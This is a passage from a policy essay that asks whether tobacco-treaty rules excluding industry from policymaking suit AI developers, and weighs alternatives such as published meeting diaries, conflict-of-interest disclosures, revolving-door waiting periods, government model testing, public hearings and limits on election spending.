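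Excluding developers would also leave other interest groups free to influence policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry among the groups that AI threatens and that might try to sway a regulator. The paper adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. The warning about other groups is fair, but few of those groups can match the developers' money or their access to the models.

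The last objection is that governments are not neutral. Birhane and colleagues describe them as deeply dependent on large technology companies' infrastructure, and many count on AI for economic growth. A ministry that runs on a company's software has reason to go easy on that company even without being lobbied. Governments also lobby for their companies abroad. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, much as Japanese embassies have helped Japan Tobacco International. A rule about contact with companies would not address any of this. China's state tobacco monopoly is an extreme version of the same problem.

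### Whether the conflict is irreconcilable

The irreconcilable conflict that the guidelines to Article 5.3 assume is real for cigarettes, which harm people who use them exactly as intended.

An AI company's interests differ from the public's, even though it can make money from a model that harms nobody and a serious accident would probably hurt its business. If it releases a model early, it keeps most of the extra profit, while other people suffer most of the harm from a disaster. It may sincerely want safe models and still want less testing than the public would choose. Makers of medicines and aircraft have the same conflict of interest, and regulators manage it while still working with them.

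How much developers' interests conflict with a treaty depends on what the treaty requires. Developers could live with a framework convention that required outside evaluations, and might even help it work. A binding cap on training, if it succeeded, would directly restrict their plans, which would put them close to the position of a cigarette company. Even a developer that favoured slower progress would care a great deal whether the limit fell just above or just below its next model, and it might prefer a limit that hurt a rival more.

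A complete ban on contact between AI companies and policymakers is hard to justify, but there is a case for keeping companies away from particular decisions, such as where to set a limit and whether a model has passed a test.

### Rules short of exclusion

Governments could publish the meeting diaries of ministers and senior officials, as Zhou and colleagues suggest for food policy. This would make it harder to give a few companies special access to a draft without anyone noticing, but it would not make access more equal. The European Commission already registers some meetings, which is how campaigners know that 77 percent of its senior members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry. Diaries can also leave out dinners, phone calls and meetings with junior staff. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough.

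Advisers, researchers and treaty delegates could be required to declare any money they receive from AI companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a well-known paper on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies, including a vice president at Meta. Consultants need the same scrutiny. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes a complaint by campaign groups that firms the European Commission hired to help with the code had conflicts of interest.

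When researchers declare their financial ties to companies, officials know to treat their advice with care, but the advice is no less biased. Abdalla and Abdalla would therefore prefer to end or sharply reduce these ties. That would be hard to do quickly because so many experts in the field have them.

A waiting period could stop officials from lobbying for an AI company soon after they leave office. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became involved with the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the AI Act. A waiting period would also make an official's contacts less valuable and give serving officials less reason to please a future employer. It would not cover people whom companies pay while they work in government, such as some technical staff in the US Congress.

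The rule could also make hiring harder for an AI regulator than for a tobacco regulator. A health ministry rarely needs to hire from a cigarette company, but an AI regulator needs people who have built large models, and most of them have worked in the industry. Strict limits might put them off public service. A ban on lobbying former colleagues after they leave government would deter fewer of them than a ban on taking any job in the industry.

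If a government pays its own experts to test models, as the UK does through its AI Security Institute, it depends less on what companies report about themselves. It also avoids relying on private auditors, who may go easy on a company that can hire someone else next time. But unless the law gives the government's experts access, a developer can withhold a model or limit the time they have with it. Public funding also doesn't protect them from pressure from a government that wants a favourable result because it has promised voters an AI boom.

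Companies could submit written evidence and answer questions in public but have no seat on the body that writes the rules. The negotiators of the tobacco convention did something similar when they held a public hearing for companies and growers before the formal talks. This would be a large change for AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that civil society groups made up only 9 percent of the committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act.

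This rule fits the conflict of interest best, because regulators would still get the companies' knowledge. Its weakness is that companies exert much of their influence earlier. One expert in the study by Wei and colleagues said the stage before a proposal exists may matter most, because it determines what the law will look like. Another said companies like to move a debate into technical details, where officials cannot easily argue with them. A company could also work through a friendly government, as British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International had the chance to do in Honduras.

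None of these rules would limit election spending. In the United States, a 2010 Supreme Court decision allows companies to spend unlimited amounts on elections, and a treaty duty that, like Article 5.3, applied only "in accordance with national law" would not change that. Campaign Legal Center proposes fuller disclosure of donors and stricter checks that super PACs are independent of candidates, but thinks only a change to the underlying law would solve the problem. The 2026 results suggest that candidates backed by AI money often lose. The spending could still affect policy if legislators avoid writing an AI law for fear that someone will spend $8 million against them in the next primary.
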